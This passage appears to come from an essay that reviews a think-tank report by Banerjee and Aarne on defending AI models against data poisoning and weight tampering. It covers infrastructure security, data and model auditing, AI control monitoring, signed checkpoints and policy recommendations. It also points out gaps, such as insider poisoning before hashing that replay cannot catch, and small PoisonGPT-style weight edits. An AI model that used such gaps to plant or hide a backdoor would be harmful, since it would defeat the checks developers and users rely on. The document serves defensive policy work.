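Banerjee and Aarne wrote their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, with government users in mind. They consider foreign states the most likely attackers and also worry about insiders, including senior executives. Anyone can try to poison public pretraining data, but most attacks on post-training data require access inside the company. They recommend several kinds of defence because they don't expect any single one to be enough.

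Infrastructure security includes strict access controls, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and programmes to detect insider threats. It protects the data before the developer records its hash, a stage that replay can't check. If an employee poisons the data at that stage, every later replay will still match.

Data auditing combines filters that look for poisoned data with records of what data a developer used and where it came from. Auditing is relevant to claims 2 and 3, which replay can't establish.

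Model auditing involves testing the finished model's behaviour and searching its weights for malicious patterns. Of these three defences, only auditing could find a harmful trait that training produced by accident. Because auditing might miss something, Banerjee and Aarne add a fourth defence, AI control, which means monitoring a model in use and blocking harmful actions.

They give direct edits to the weights a lower priority because they consider such edits easy to detect. Their examples are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. An edit as small as PoisonGPT's is much harder to spot, so their confidence seems misplaced, especially for users who have no earlier checkpoints for comparison. They recommend signed checkpoints to prevent an attacker from swapping one model for another. Exact replay would also reveal an edit made before signing, which a signature can't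 do.

Banerjee and Aarne also make four recommendations to the US government:

- Intelligence agencies should test the security of AI companies' infrastructure, and private security firms should try to poison frontier models.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology should write voluntary security guidance for the whole life of a model.
- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can share information about threats.
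- Government research agencies should fund new programmes on detecting compromised models, securing infrastructure and AI control.

The poisoning exercises would produce a realistic estimate of how much poison gets past a developer's filters, which data audits currently lack. The guidance could recommend that developers keep the seeds, hashes and checkpoints needed for a later replay. The sharing centre could be especially useful for published corpora, because once one developer has found an example of poison, others can search their own data for the same text.
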